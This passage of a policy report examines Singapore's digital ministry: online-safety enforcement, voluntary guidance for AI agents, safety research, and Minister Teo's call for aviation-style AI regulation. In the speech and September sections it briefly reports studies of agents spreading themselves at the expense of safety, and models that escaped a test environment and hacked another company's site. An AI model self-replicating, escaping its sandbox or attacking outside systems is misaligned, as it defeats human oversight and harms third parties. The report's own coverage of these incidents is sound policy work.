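Some of the Commission's work overlaps with AI policy. Ng discussed cases of sexual extortion involving AI in *500+ reports in 2 months*, a podcast presented by Zachariah (2026). A woman interviewed in AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) had spent two years dealing with AI-generated videos that showed a stranger kissing and groping her. The article appeared six days after the Commission opened, so the victims' wish for a simpler process was a first reaction to the Commission, not an assessment of its performance.

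### Several laws and several enforcers

The Commission did not replace the older laws on online behaviour, which Koh (2026) called an "alphabet soup" in *OSRA, OCHA, POHA*. IMDA requires large social media services such as Facebook and TikTok to moderate content, give users a way to report it and keep harmful advertisements away from children. In the two years before the Commission opened, IMDA also issued a code for app stores and published assessments of the social media services' performance.

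The police and the courts, which are outside the ministry, have other powers. The police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams, including those that use AI. Victims of harassment, doxxing and stalking can still use the Protection from Harassment Act against the person responsible, and the courts can issue protection orders under it.

Parliament also passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act in 2024 to stop the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing election candidates. The Act's rules on deepfakes are binding, but they protect only candidates during elections. A private individual targeted by a deepfake would turn to the Commission or the courts.

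With so many routes, a victim could easily approach the wrong office. The Commission therefore has what it calls a "no-wrong-door policy", under which any agency the victim contacts first will direct them to the right help. This is sensible, but there would be little need for it if MDDI handled all of online safety. Wong's case for one ministry was about coordinating strategy, and on online safety the ministry has coordinated with other enforcers more than it has taken over their work.

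### Voluntary rules for AI agents

The ministry has been much slower to make binding rules for AI. Its main instrument for AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision, is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. IMDA released it in January 2026, and Teo announced it at the World Economic Forum. The framework builds on a general AI framework from 2020, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework*, so this approach is older than both the merger and the new name.

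The framework is guidance for organisations that use agents. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in May that these organisations should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. They therefore need to decide in advance where an agent must stop and wait for approval. Organisations should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can access.

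Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, had asked what would cause the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI did not name a trigger. It said uses of agents and the right safeguards for them were still evolving, and that it would watch how sectors applied the principles and adjust the framework as needed.

Alex Yeo, another member, pressed a similar point in July, asking what risk thresholds would justify regulation and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. MDDI (2026) replied with three considerations: how people use the technology, what harm it might cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. These considerations are sensible, but they are not thresholds, and a company could not use them to tell whether its own system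 was likely to be regulated. The ministry did not commit either way on human oversight.

The ministry mainly argued that existing laws already cover many AI risks. An employer that uses AI to choose staff, for example, would still have to follow the Workplace Fairness Act. In October 2025, when Andre Low asked about regulating agents, MDDI (2025) listed that Act among the laws covering AI risks. The ministry still described the Act as "upcoming" in July 2026, so at least one of the protections it cited was not yet available.

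The ministry has a reasonable case for starting with guidance. Agents are changing quickly, and the ministry told Yeo that voluntary guidelines give regulators useful feedback before they set future policies. Sector regulators can also go into more detail than a general framework. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has consulted on AI risk guidelines for finance, and the Ministry of Health has updated its guidelines for healthcare. But a firm can ignore IMDA's framework without legal consequences unless its agent also breaks another law.

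MDDI kept to this position through the summer. In August it answered a question about tighter requirements by pointing back to its reply to Yeo. It did so again in September, when it described IMDA's transparency guidelines for AI chatbots as a "voluntary baseline".

CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October that Teo's ministry was considering stronger protections as AI systems became more autonomous. No one had yet reported a cyberattack on a Singapore government agency by an unsupervised AI agent. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Jasmin Lau told Parliament on 4 November that the government was working with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for agents. Neither announcement introduced binding rules.

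### Research and testing

The ministry has also tried to give Singapore a role in AI safety research. In April 2025 it hosted the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a week before the general election, as Teo noted in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025). IMDA set up the exchange, which led to the Singapore Consensus, a document listing the problems researchers thought most important to work on. The Consensus does not bind governments or companies.

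Teo spoke about risk at much greater length at the second exchange, in May 2026, than she had when explaining the ministry's new name two years earlier (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She was worried about convincing fakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs and dependence on a few foreign companies. She also raised loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop an AI system, and mentioned studies suggesting that some agents try to spread themselves at the expense of safety.

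In the speech, Teo described a new scheme for accrediting private companies that test AI systems. She said businesses wanted to test their systems but did not know which testers to trust. Accreditation would set a standard for the testers. She did not say that anyone would have to use accredited testers, so the scheme seems to be voluntary, even for the businesses whose systems most need testing.

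IMDA has also worked on international standards. In April 2026, it and Enterprise Singapore, the government's business development agency, proposed a standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). A common test would let buyers compare results from different testers. None of this research and testing work clearly depended on the merger, because IMDA was already one of MCI's boards.

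### Teo's position in September 2026

On 17 September 2026 Teo wrote on LinkedIn that AI would eventually need a safety system like civil aviation's. Five days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on developers to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. That summer OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's site, the journalist Lee (2026) wrote in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*.

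Teo argued that people board aircraft because thousands of standards and regulations cover how companies build and service them, train staff, and manage airports and airspace. She said the industry could not have expanded without those assurances, and that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time.

She did not set a date and said safeguards for advanced AI needed more research and testing. In the meantime, Singapore would develop these safeguards while continuing to adopt the technology. Neither report of her post shows her supporting or opposing a slowdown.

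Teo's comparison with aviation also shows how far Singapore's current approach is from the one she described. Airlines have to follow safety regulations, whereas her examples of Singapore's work were a toolkit (AI Verify), a body that evaluates models (the Singapore AI Safety Institute) and reference guides (the governance frameworks). These could provide the technical basis for regulation later, but they do not yet give the public the kind of assurance that air passengers have.

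Five days later, at an event alongside the United Nations General Assembly, she said that "trust allows innovation to scale". She had made a similar argument in May, when she called safety part of what Singapore had to offer as an AI hub. According to *AI innovation should be measured by impact on people* (Lee, 2026), she also said that almost 70 per cent of public officers regularly used AI tools, and that the government was exploring agents that could take over whole workflows while officials stayed accountable for important decisions.

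The merger did make a difference here, because since October 2023 the ministry that promotes safeguards for AI has also run GovTech. Teo could therefore speak both for the safeguards and for the government's own use of AI. She can also test the framework for agents on government systems, but her ministry has a stake in those systems succeeding.

Teo repeated that no country could deal with AI safety alone. AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026) reported that she wanted to work with countries that had set up AI safety institutes and to watch closely for uses where the risks were imminent. Asked about rivalry between the United States and China, she said Singapore would avoid relying on a single source of technology. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reported that she added in early October that AI should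 be part of the defence against AI threats, along with human oversight and clear limits on what AI may do.

### The National AI Council

By then Wong had put a new body above the ministry on AI strategy. In his budget speech of 12 February 2026, he announced a National AI Council, which he would chair. Fortune (2026) reported that the council would oversee "national AI missions" in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare.

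Wong said that he wanted research, regulation and investment promotion to be better coordinated, so that agencies would "act in concert and pull in the same direction", according to TechNode Global (2026). His reason for bringing digital work together in one ministry in 2024 was very similar. The most likely explanation for the council is that AI policy had spread well beyond MDDI's remit. Hospitals, banks and factories answer to other ministries and regulators, and a prime minister is better placed than the minister for digital development to settle disagreements between them.

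MDDI kept a role in AI policy after Wong created the council. Three months later, in May 2026, Teo announced the update to the National AI Strategy, and her ministry published the update's ten priorities. These included more computing power, wider use of AI in government, better access to data, and stronger AI testing and safety capabilities. The update revised a strategy that Wong had launched in December 2023, after the merger but seven months before the ministry changed its name. MDDI now appears to develop and explain much of the strategy, and to handle general AI governance through IMDA, while the council sets the direction.

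Other ministers have taken on some of the work with foreign governments and AI companies. On 13 October 2026, K Shanmugam, the minister coordinating national security, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked leading AI companies for more transparency and cooperation on future threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents so that other countries and companies could learn from them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).
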